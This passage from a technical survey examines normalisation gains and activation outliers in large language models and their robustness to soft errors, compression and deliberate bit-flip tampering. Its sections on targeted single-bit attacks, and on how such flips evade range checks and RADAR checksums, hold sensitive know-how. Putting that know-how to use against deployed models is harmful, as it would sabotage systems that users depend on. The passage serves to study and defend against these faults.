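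Earlier, in 2024, *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz) examined a modified softmax designed to prevent outliers. In full precision, models trained with it did worse on new tasks and on texts of a different length from those in training.

Qiu and colleagues capped the values in the residual stream while training models with 2 billion parameters. With ordinary attention, training diverged when the cap was 10 or 100. A cap of 1,000 allowed training to finish, but the loss spiked frequently and ended 0.006 nats higher. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003 nats. Extreme values apparently serve a useful function in a standard model, and a gate can perform most of that function instead.

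The two groups got different results with DynamicTanh. It did no harm in the New York models, but in the 2-billion-parameter models it raised the loss by 0.259 nats, or 30% higher perplexity. Different learning rates may explain the discrepancy. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043. With DynamicTanh, training diverged at that rate and at 0.001, and succeeded only at 0.0005. The New York team used 0.0003 in its normalisation tests, which is too low to reveal any advantage RMSNorm has at high learning rates.

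Gates also closed most of this gap. With gated attention, the DynamicTanh model's loss was 0.084 nats higher than that of a similarly gated RMSNorm model. Adding another gate after each DynamicTanh layer reduced the difference to 0.018 nats. The New York finding that models can perform just as well without massive activations therefore holds for its own recipe, but at higher learning rates a model may need another way to adjust the strength of its signals.

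### Dropping or sharing the gains

All these designs change how the model processes activations, but researchers have also changed the gains themselves. The simplest option is to leave them out, as in the early OLMo models. This reduces prediction quality only slightly, at least in the small models that Wang and colleagues trained. But it does not prevent outliers. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues in which outlier channels persisted after the LayerNorm weights were removed. It does not prevent fragility either, since OLMo-7B still has super weights.

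Another option is to use a single gain for the whole module, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) did in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, a method for making models easier to run with 4-bit numbers. A shared gain cannot amplify one channel more than another, so an edit like the one in LLaMA-2-13B is impossible. But the matrices that follow can still treat channels differently, and in GPT-2 a shared gain did not stop outlier activations from forming. The shared gain is also more powerful than any one of the thousands it replaces, because it scales every channel. Doubling it doubles the block's entire input and, in an attention block without further normalisation, quadruples every attention score.

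### Storing the gain as an offset from 1

Qwen3-Next keeps a gain for every channel but stores it differently. Alibaba Cloud explains that in Qwen3, which also normalises queries and keys, some normalisation weights had become abnormally large. Qwen3-Next therefore uses zero-centred RMSNorm and applies weight decay to the normalisation weights. The documentation of MaxText, an open-source library for training language models, shows how this works. The module multiplies each channel by

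$$g_i = 1 + \omega_i,$$

where the stored number $\omega_i$ starts at 0. Weight decay pulls stored numbers towards 0, so here it pulls the gain towards 1, where the gain has no effect. With ordinary storage, the same decay would pull the gain towards 0 and gradually silence the channel.

Liu, Costello and Costello (2025), in *Zero-centered Re-parameterization of LayerNorm*, a post on the website of the company Ceramic AI, had proposed this storage a few months earlier. They also suggested why large gains might be a problem in training. The next matrix sees the gain only through the product $P_{jk} = g_j W_{jk}$. If $G_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $P_{jk}$, one step of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes the product by approximately

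$$\Delta P_{jk} \approx -\eta\left(g_j^2\,G_k + W_{jk}\sum_m W_{jm}\,G_m\right).$$

The first term grows with the square of the gain, so it is 90,000 times as large at a gain of 300 as at a gain of 1. Adam rescales the updates, which largely cancels one of the two factors of 300, but the product still moves about 300 times as far.

The measured benefit is small so far. Liu and colleagues trained models with 500 million parameters and found performance differences mostly within noise, even when they raised the learning rate of the gains 100-fold. Decaying the offsets made the gains slightly less spread out. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) uses zero-centred RMSNorm in every normaliser to limit the growth of the gains, but *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports no test of this change alone.

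How a model stores its gains also changes what an edit does. Setting a stored value to 0 removes the channel from the block's input in LLaMA-2, which stores the gain itself. In Qwen3-Next, which stores the gain's offset from 1, the same edit sets the gain to 1, which is the reset that destroyed LLaMA-2-13B's predictions.

Storing gains as offsets from 1 also makes small gains less precise. Liu and colleagues favour offsets because floating-point numbers are most finely spaced near 0, so gains close to 1 are stored more precisely. But a gain of 0.004 has an offset of −0.996, and in the common 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers near that value are about 0.004 apart. Rounding could therefore change this gain by nearly half, whereas storing it directly would keep the error below 1%.

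### Scaling that depends on the input

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SeeDNorm* that using the same gain for every token may not suit inputs that vary widely, especially since RMSNorm discards the length of each token's vector. Their module adjusts the gain according to the input and uses a tanh function to limit the influence of outliers on the adjustment. The adjustment starts at zero and the ordinary gains start at 1, so training begins with a standard RMSNorm. SeeDNorm keeps a static gain for each channel, so it is still possible to edit a single gain.

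Qiu and colleagues tested two other changes with extreme channels in mind. PreAffine adds a second set of learned multipliers, $\lambda$, before the division:

$$y = \text{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x).$$

A large multiplier can make a channel dominate the root mean square even if its value in the residual stream is ordinary. GatedNorm instead adds a small network after the normaliser:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big), \qquad y = \text{RMSNorm}(x).$$

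The network reduces the vector to a few numbers (16 in one version), applies the smooth swish function, and computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each channel. The model can then scale down channels directly, without using an outlier.

All models in the table have gated attention. The activations and losses come from models with 2 billion parameters. The benchmark scores are averages over 11 tests and come from models with about 24 billion parameters. The last column gives the scores with weights and activations rounded to 4 bits.

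| Normaliser | Largest activation | Loss (nats) | Gain furthest from 1 | Score | Score with 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 2,800 | 1.957 | 0.004 | 52.71 | 50.89 |
| With PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | 0.06 | 52.99 | 49.84 |
| With GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | 0.73 | 54.79 | 53.43 |

(The paper calls 0.73 a deviation from 1, but the two figures it gives for comparison are gains, so 0.73 is presumably a gain too.)

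GatedNorm is the change most likely to make resetting a gain to 1 harmless. If its most extreme gain is 0.73, a reset multiplies a channel by at most about 1.4. The gains seem to have stayed near 1 because the model no longer had an extreme channel for them to suppress.

PreAffine might do the opposite. In one model, its multiplier for channel 1326 reached 7.19, while the channel's ordinary gain was 0.06. An ordinary gain changes one channel of the block's input, but this multiplier acts before the division by the root mean square, so it affects the divisor that all channels share. If channel 1326 dominates the root mean square, reducing its multiplier to 1 would make every other channel larger. The extreme value has partly moved from the activations into a parameter, and editing that parameter could disturb the whole vector.

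The Qwen Team later tested GatedNorm by training a 28-layer model at three times its optimal learning rate. Adding the gate, with everything else unchanged, cut loss spikes from 32.0 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps. In models without the gate, the outliers grew almost in proportion to the learning rate. This supports the idea that a standard model uses extreme values to keep its signals under control during training. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a version of the gate to read its residual stream, and the team reports no loss spikes in its full training run.

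### Gains in released models

Liu and colleagues also plotted the mean and variance of the gains in each normalisation module of several released models. Both tended to grow with depth. The means lay between 0 and 1 in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi-4, but in Gemma 3 some reached about 300 and others were negative.

They suspect that the first three models were trained with weight decay on ordinary gains, which pulled those gains towards 0. OLMo 2's published training settings support this, but the post does not establish it for the other two. The negative values in Gemma 3 may be offsets rather than gains, because Google's code for Gemma also stores each gain as an offset from 1. If the plot shows the stored numbers, a value of −0.5 means a gain of 0.5.

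The effect of a reset therefore depends on the model family as well as the channel. A module's average gain cannot show which channels are vulnerable, because changing one of 4,096 gains from 1 to 0.004 lowers the mean by only 0.0002.

### Smaller peaks and single edits

The New York team and the Qwen researchers showed that training can produce good models with small peaks. Neither group measured the damage from changing a single weight in a finished model, so their results do not show that such models are harder to break.

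Lowering the peak in the residual stream does not necessarily lower the value after normalisation, which is what a gain multiplies. Suppose one of 4,096 channels has a value of 3,818 and the rest are around 0.4, as in the earlier example from LLaMA-2-13B. Dividing by the root mean square turns 3,818 into 64.0. A peak of 92 would still become 61.7 if the other channels stayed around 0.4, but only about 11 if they were around 8, which is possible in a sandwich-norm model because every block adds a normalised vector. The effect of reducing the peak from 3,818 to 92 therefore depends on the size of the other channels, which the New York tables do not include.

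The same caution applies to *μnit Scaling* (2025), a method for training with 8-bit numbers. In the paper's comparison of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, those trained in the standard way had outliers in the inputs to attention and feed-forward blocks at every size, while those trained with the new method had none. But in the standard models these inputs come from the residual stream before normalisation, so the comparison does not show how large any channel is when a gain multiplies it. A block may also be sensitive to a channel with a small normalised value if the block's matrix row for that channel is large.

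Of the results here, the 4-bit scores come closest to measuring peaks and robustness together. PreAffine cut the largest activation in the 24-billion-parameter model from 1,960 to 988, yet that model lost 3.2 points when rounded to 4 bits, compared with 1.8 for the model with plain RMSNorm and 1.4 for the one with GatedNorm. Smaller peaks therefore did not reliably make the models more robust, even to rounding. Rounding also differs from a single large edit because it spreads small errors over all the weights and activations.

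Released models give mixed evidence on whether normalising after each block protects a model from damage. Gemma-2-9B normalises this way and was hard to damage, but Gemma-3-4B, which has a similar design, performed much worse without its massive activations.

Folding a finished model's gains into the next matrices would not help, because each matrix would then have a sensitive row for the sensitive channel. A model trained without gains might learn a different function, but it could also end up with equally sensitive rows.

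Because scaling a gain is equivalent to scaling the matching matrix rows, researchers could compare designs fairly even when some models have no gains. They could take pairs of models that differ in one design choice, multiply each channel's contribution to each block by the same factor, one channel at a time, and record the worst perplexity. They would edit the gain if the model has one and the matching matrix rows otherwise.

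## 2025–2026: hardware faults, compression and tampering

Editing every channel in turn and recording the worst perplexity measures worst-case robustness, the damage from the most harmful edit of a given kind. This measure suits tampering, because someone who wants to ruin a model can search for that edit. Hardware faults hit weights at random, regardless of what the weights do, so they are better described by average-case robustness, the damage expected from an edit at a random place.

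Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested random and targeted bit flips in the same models. They stored the attention and feed-forward matrices as 8-bit integers and ran 1,000 trials in which each bit had a 0.0003 chance of flipping. In a separate test, they flipped one chosen bit in an undamaged copy. The table gives perplexity on WikiText.

| Model | Intact | Random flips per trial | Trials above 100 | Worst trial | One chosen flip |
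|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.18 | 15.5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 934 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 15.7 million | 34 in 1,000 | 32,500 | 428,000 |

The rare random failures seem to occur when a flip hits a critical bit. In OPT-125M, a small older model, Liu and Chen narrowed down the flips in failed trials and found single bits that reproduced the collapse on their own. If such bits cause all the failures, Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate implies that it has roughly 115 of them among about 52 billion. The single failure in LLaMA-2-7B would imply about three, but one event is too few for a reliable estimate.

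The chosen bit in LLaMA-2-7B is in the value matrix of layer 1's attention block, in the row for channel 1512, one of the two outlier channels that the Fudan group had identified in that model. Liu and Chen recorded the largest input that each channel sends to this matrix, measured after the gain, and channel 1512 ranked first of 4,096 with 9.44. Massive activations first appear in this model at the output of layer 1, after the attention block, so an outlier channel can be prominent before any massive activation exists. This makes it more plausible that channel 2100 is already large at the same point in LLaMA-2-13B.

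The same measurement sets a lower limit on the gain of channel 1512. With 4,096 channels, no normalised value can exceed 64, so the gain's magnitude must be at least 9.44/64, or about 0.15. If the gain is positive, resetting it to 1 would amplify the channel at most sevenfold, compared with perhaps 30-fold for channel 2100 in the 13B model. The 7B model might therefore still work after this edit, which ruins the 13B model.

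### How a flipped bit changes a number

The float16 format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent $E$ and ten for the mantissa $M$. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{1024}\right).$$

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, use the number 0.5, for which $E = 14$ and $M = 0$, to illustrate the effect of a bit flip. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit makes $M = 1$ and changes the number to 0.5005. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to $E$ and changes the number to $2^{15}$, or 32,768.

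Flipping a mantissa bit changes a number by at most half its value, whereas flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 2, 4, 16, 256 or 65,536. One flip can therefore multiply a gain by four. That was the smallest change the Fudan group tried, and it raised LLaMA-2-13B's perplexity to 258.

The bfloat16 format has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight that shares its scale.

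Experiments support this arithmetic. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that integers recovered best from flips, followed by float16, 32-bit floats and bfloat16. They also flipped chosen bit positions in float16 calculations while Phi-3.5-mini processed a prompt. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.8% when they flipped the highest exponent bit, but stayed above 80% for every other bit. A random flip hits the highest exponent bit one time in 16, so that bit's 21-point loss would add about 1.3 points to the average loss. Random flips at the same stage lowered accuracy by almost exactly that amount (84.0% to 82.7%), which suggests that one bit position accounts for nearly all the harm.

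Mantissa flips have little effect. In an experiment with *GoldenTransformer* (2025), a tool for simulating faults, single mantissa flips significantly raised GPT-2's perplexity in only one of the ten layers tested. With ten comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance.

### Random faults in weights and calculations

A soft error is a random, temporary bit flip. Radiation, unstable voltage and ageing chips can cause one. Huang and colleagues simulated soft errors in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Gemma-7B on 13 tests, flipping one random bit per run in either an intermediate result or a stored weight. For each kind of fault, the table gives accuracy averaged over the three models when the flip happened at the most harmful of three stages (reading the prompt, producing the first token or writing the rest).

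| Test | No fault | Fault in a calculation | Fault in a stored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.3% | 73.4% | 74.9% |
| BoolQ (reading) | 83.7% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |

On the last two tests, where answers are long, a damaged weight does relatively more harm than a fault in a calculation, because the weight affects every token the model writes, while the calculation fault happens only once.

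Huang and colleagues also compared how faults in different parts of the last layer affected accuracy on BoolQ. Faults at the down matrix lowered accuracy most, from 82–85% to 76.8% in Phi, 72.1% in DeepSeek and 74.6% in Gemma. The gate and up matrices were the most resilient, and the normalisers fell in between. The team attributes this to the down matrix compressing a long vector into a shorter one, which concentrates errors, while the gate and up matrices spread them out.

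*ReaLM* (2025) points to a different cause, the single divisor that a normaliser applies to all channels. In OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, the parts most sensitive to errors were those followed by a normaliser. A large error in one channel increases the divisor, which shrinks the other channels and can nearly erase the token's other information.

The normaliser's calculations are much less sensitive. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, injected faults into individual GPU instructions while running six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. A single random fault disturbed 21.7% of runs on average, usually by crashing the program. Of the faults that altered a normaliser's output, generally fewer than 2% changed the model's answer, compared with about 3% to 6% for attention and feed-forward blocks and over 18% for the final output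 matrix in one model.

This result does not show that the gains are safe. Chai and colleagues disturbed calculations, and a fault in a normaliser's calculation is temporary. A damaged gain rescales its channel for every token until someone reloads the model. Huang and colleagues' random flips in stored weights may have hit some gains, but their paper gives no separate result for gains. Liu and Chen excluded the gains.

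In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped many random bits at once in the weights of three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, then gave the models problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. They compared faults in the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks, the output matrix and the table of token vectors, but did not test the normalisers. The attention and feed-forward blocks were the most sensitive. As the share of flipped bits in these blocks rose from one in $10^{10}$ to one in $10^8$, the typical failure changed from faulty reasoning to strings of malformed tokens. The token table withstood much higher rates.

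Liu and Chen's models usually survived a flip rate 30,000 times as high as one in $10^8$. The number format probably explains most of this difference, because Liu and Chen flipped bits of integers while Wen and colleagues used floating-point weights. In a model with 7 billion such weights, a rate of one in $10^{10}$ flips the highest exponent bit of 0.7 weights on average, and a rate of one in $10^8$ flips it in 70. The collapse therefore begins at about the rate at which the first weight becomes extremely large.

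Faults are rarer than this in well-protected machines. Wen and colleagues give a typical rate of one wrong bit in $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ for server memory with error correction. LLaMA-2-13B occupies about $2 \times 10^{11}$ bits at 16 bits per weight, so about two of its bits would be wrong at the higher rate. Its gains occupy only 6.6 million bits, and the chance that at least one of those is wrong at that rate is about one in 15,000. Random faults are therefore unlikely to reproduce the Fudan result.

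### A single flip chosen to do harm

Someone who chooses which bit to flip does not depend on such odds. Guo and colleagues searched seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for a single flip that destroys accuracy, and in bfloat16 they found one in every model. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, one flip took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 68% to 0%, Gemma-3-12B from 72% to 0% and Qwen3-14B from 77% to 0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged models had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The researchers tested only 100 questions per flip and reported the best of three searches, but neither choice could explain drops this large.

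The search requires full access to a copy of the weights and the ability to run the model on sample text. Carrying out the attack also requires a way to change bits in the victim's memory. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, but Guo and colleagues simulated their flips in software.

Their work provides the best evidence so far that a single gain can be critical in a newer model. They list a normalisation module alongside the down matrix as locations of critical bits, but give no separate accuracy for it. Results for a compressed Gemma-3-12B also point to the parameters outside the large matrices. When the team could flip bits only in the 8-bit weights, no single flip was enough on MMLU, and the worst result took five. When they could also flip bits in the parameters left in floating point, they found 22 flips that were each sufficient. Those parameters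 include the gains but may also include the token table, so the comparison does not prove that a gain was responsible.

The damage depends heavily on which bit is flipped. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took 64 bits from each of five search methods and flipped them one at a time. In LLaMA-2-7B, 61 of the 64 flips chosen by one method raised perplexity from a baseline of 8.43 to above 1,000, while none of those chosen by another did. In Gemma-2-2B, no method found more than three bits that raised perplexity that far. The team suspects, but has not tested, that activation outliers explain Gemma's resilience, which would fit the earlier tests of Gemma-2.

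The 61 critical bits Wang and colleagues found seem too many to fit Liu and Chen's result. At Liu and Chen's flip rate, that many would cause about 18 failures in 1,000 trials of LLaMA-2-7B, and they saw only one. But the two teams stored the weights differently. Wang and colleagues used one scale for a whole matrix, so a flip could change any entry by as much as the matrix's largest weight. Liu and Chen used a separate scale for each output, which usually makes the change smaller. The number of critical bits therefore depends on the storage format as well as the model.

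The drop in accuracy can understate the damage. At most one of those 61 flips in LLaMA-2-7B cut MMLU accuracy by half or more, but the model scored only 47.1% to begin with, so even a fall to the 25% expected from guessing would be a relative loss of 47%. Mistral-7B started at 64.1%, so the same fall would be a 61% loss, and 62 of the same method's 64 flips cut its accuracy by at least half.

An attacker may not need the target's exact weights. Wang and colleagues also flipped bits at the same positions in image-and-text models built on these language models. All 64 positions from the most damaging method for LLaMA-2-7B cut accuracy by at least half in the three image-and-text models built on it. Further training had evidently not moved the vulnerable positions, and Qin and colleagues had found the same for critical neurons.

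### What compression shows about scale

Compression changes nearly every weight, but usually by a small amount. Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, grouped the weights of each attention and feed-forward matrix into clusters, usually 16 to 64, and replaced every weight with the average of its cluster. They left the normalisation gains, the token table and the output matrix unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's perplexity on WikiText rose only from 8.64 to 9.08 without retraining.

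They next changed the shared values in one matrix, the gate matrix of layer 10, and kept each weight in its cluster.

| Shared values in the matrix | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9.08 |
| All halved | 9.18 |
| All doubled | 9.59 |
| Replaced with random values in the same order | 9.17 |
| Shuffled among the clusters | 20.67 |
| Replaced with the square root of their size, keeping the sign | 1,160 |
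| The same, then rescaled to the original mean and variance | 9.09 |

Taking square roots preserves the order of the weights but enlarges small ones; for example, 0.01 becomes 0.1. The variance of the matrix grew 55-fold, making a typical weight about seven times as large. Rescaling repaired almost all the damage, so the wrong scale had caused it and the exact values hardly mattered.

Small distortions add up when they shift the scale in many layers. Aizpurua and colleagues replaced the shared values with random ones in the same order, working from the last layer towards the first. After they had changed two layers, perplexity was more than 100,000 times its baseline. When they matched the mean and variance of each matrix to the original, perplexity stayed within 1.6 times the baseline until they had changed 56% of the layers. Correcting the scale delayed the collapse but did not prevent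 it, probably because the random values also changed the shape of the distribution.

The results also help to show what is unusual about the gain edit, which makes one channel larger relative to all the others. Doubling a whole matrix keeps the proportions between channels, and it added only 0.05 nats to the loss, whereas multiplying one gain by four in LLaMA-2-13B added 3.8 nats. The comparison is loose, because the factors and models differ and layer 10 is less sensitive than layer 1. In layer 1 of the Llama model, shifting all the shared values by the same amount was enough to raise perplexity to 117.

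Compression software usually leaves the gains in 16-bit or 32-bit floating point, mainly because they take up little space. At two bytes each, the 414,720 gains of LLaMA-2-13B occupy 0.83 MB of the model's 26 GB. Storing them in 8 bits would save only 0.41 MB, and any rounding error in a gain before an attention block would affect all 15,360 matrix entries that the gain scales.

Gains also vary too much in size to be stored accurately at evenly spaced levels. If the largest gain in a module is 1, an 8-bit scale has steps of about 0.008, and rounding would nearly double a gain of 0.004, like the one Qiu and colleagues found. Floating point avoids this because its steps are smaller for smaller numbers, but it brings back the exponent bits that make a bit flip so damaging.

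### Protective checks and their costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits, commonly 8 for every 64, that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit in each small group. For LLaMA-2-13B, the extra bits take up about 3.3 GB, of which 0.1 MB protects the gains. Error correction protects against most random faults, but Huang and colleagues point out that not every processor or on-chip memory has full coverage. The hardware may also be unable to repair two flips in the same group. Nor does error correction protect against changes made to the file before the machine loaded it, because the hardware then preserves the altered value.

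Checksums can detect errors in a matrix multiplication. If $A$ holds the input vectors as rows and $Y = AW$, then adding up the rows must give the same result before and after:

$$\mathbf{1}^{\top}Y = (\mathbf{1}^{\top}A)\,W .$$

Huang and colleagues applied this check only to the more sensitive matrices, which account for about 31% of the multiplication work, and estimate that it prevents 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults. The equation holds for any $W$, including one with a wrong entry, so the check detects errors that occur during a multiplication but not a weight that was already wrong. They also proposed generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This caught 82% of harmful calculation faults and delayed the first token by only 3.4%, but it has the same limitation, because a model with a damaged gain would produce the same wrong token both times.

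Detecting altered weights requires a trusted record to compare them with, and is of little use without a clean copy to restore. Liu and Chen measured the overhead of RADAR, an older method that keeps a short checksum for every 512 weights. It added 0.05% to storage and 2% to 5% to the time needed to read a prompt. The time per generated token barely changed in the smallest model but rose by 131% in the largest. Liu and Chen could also defeat RADAR by making a second change that left the checksum the same. In their random-flip test, every model protected by RADAR failed, because RADAR switches off each group in which it finds an error and the errors were spread throughout the model.

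A cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that is practically impossible to forge, detects even changes that cancel each other out. At 2 GB per second, hashing all the gains of LLaMA-2-13B would take less than a millisecond, so a server could repeat the check often. A spare copy of the gains would take up only another 0.83 MB.

Range checks add less overhead but catch fewer changes. A rule that no weight may exceed the normal maximum would catch a jump from 0.5 to 32,768. But Guo and colleagues accepted only flips that kept the weight within the normal range of its layer, so the rule would have missed them all. It would probably also miss the reset in LLaMA-2-13B, since 1 is an ordinary value for a gain.

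Running a few test prompts when the model loads would reveal a perplexity of 83,224 but could miss subtler damage. With one of Wang and colleagues' search methods, at least 14 of the 64 flips in LLaMA-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, although accuracy fell by less than a tenth. The test should therefore also measure how varied the answers are. It can still miss a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and other researchers have planted such behaviour with a single flip. It also cannot detect a fault that occurs after loading.

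If a model fails its tests and no trusted copy is available, *BitFlipScope* (2025) offers a way to find the damaged block. The method slightly strengthens and weakens each block's output in turn and measures how much the loss changes. A corrupted block should stand out because its output affects the loss abnormally. Since a few early blocks have a strong effect even in healthy models, it would help to know how much the loss normally changes for each block.

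Liu and Chen's defence mixes the channels before each matrix multiplication, so that no single matrix entry acts on an extreme channel alone. With this defence, it took 12,197 bit changes to reproduce the failure that one had caused in LLaMA-2-7B. Prompt reading took 5% to 14% longer, and token generation 0.5% to 10% longer. The method does not protect the gains, which act before the mixing. Folding the gains into the matrices first, as *QuaRot* does, would leave no separate gain to corrupt, but Liu and Chen did not test this as a defence.

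Guarding only the gains would also leave critical matrix entries exposed, such as the super weights and the entry that Liu and Chen flipped in layer 1 of LLaMA-2-7B. Guarding the most vulnerable matrix as well would not be enough. When Guo and colleagues excluded the matrix with the most critical bits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from their search, they still found 18 flips elsewhere that could each ruin the model. A hash of the complete file covers every weight and would take about 13 seconds for LLaMA-2-13B at the same speed.
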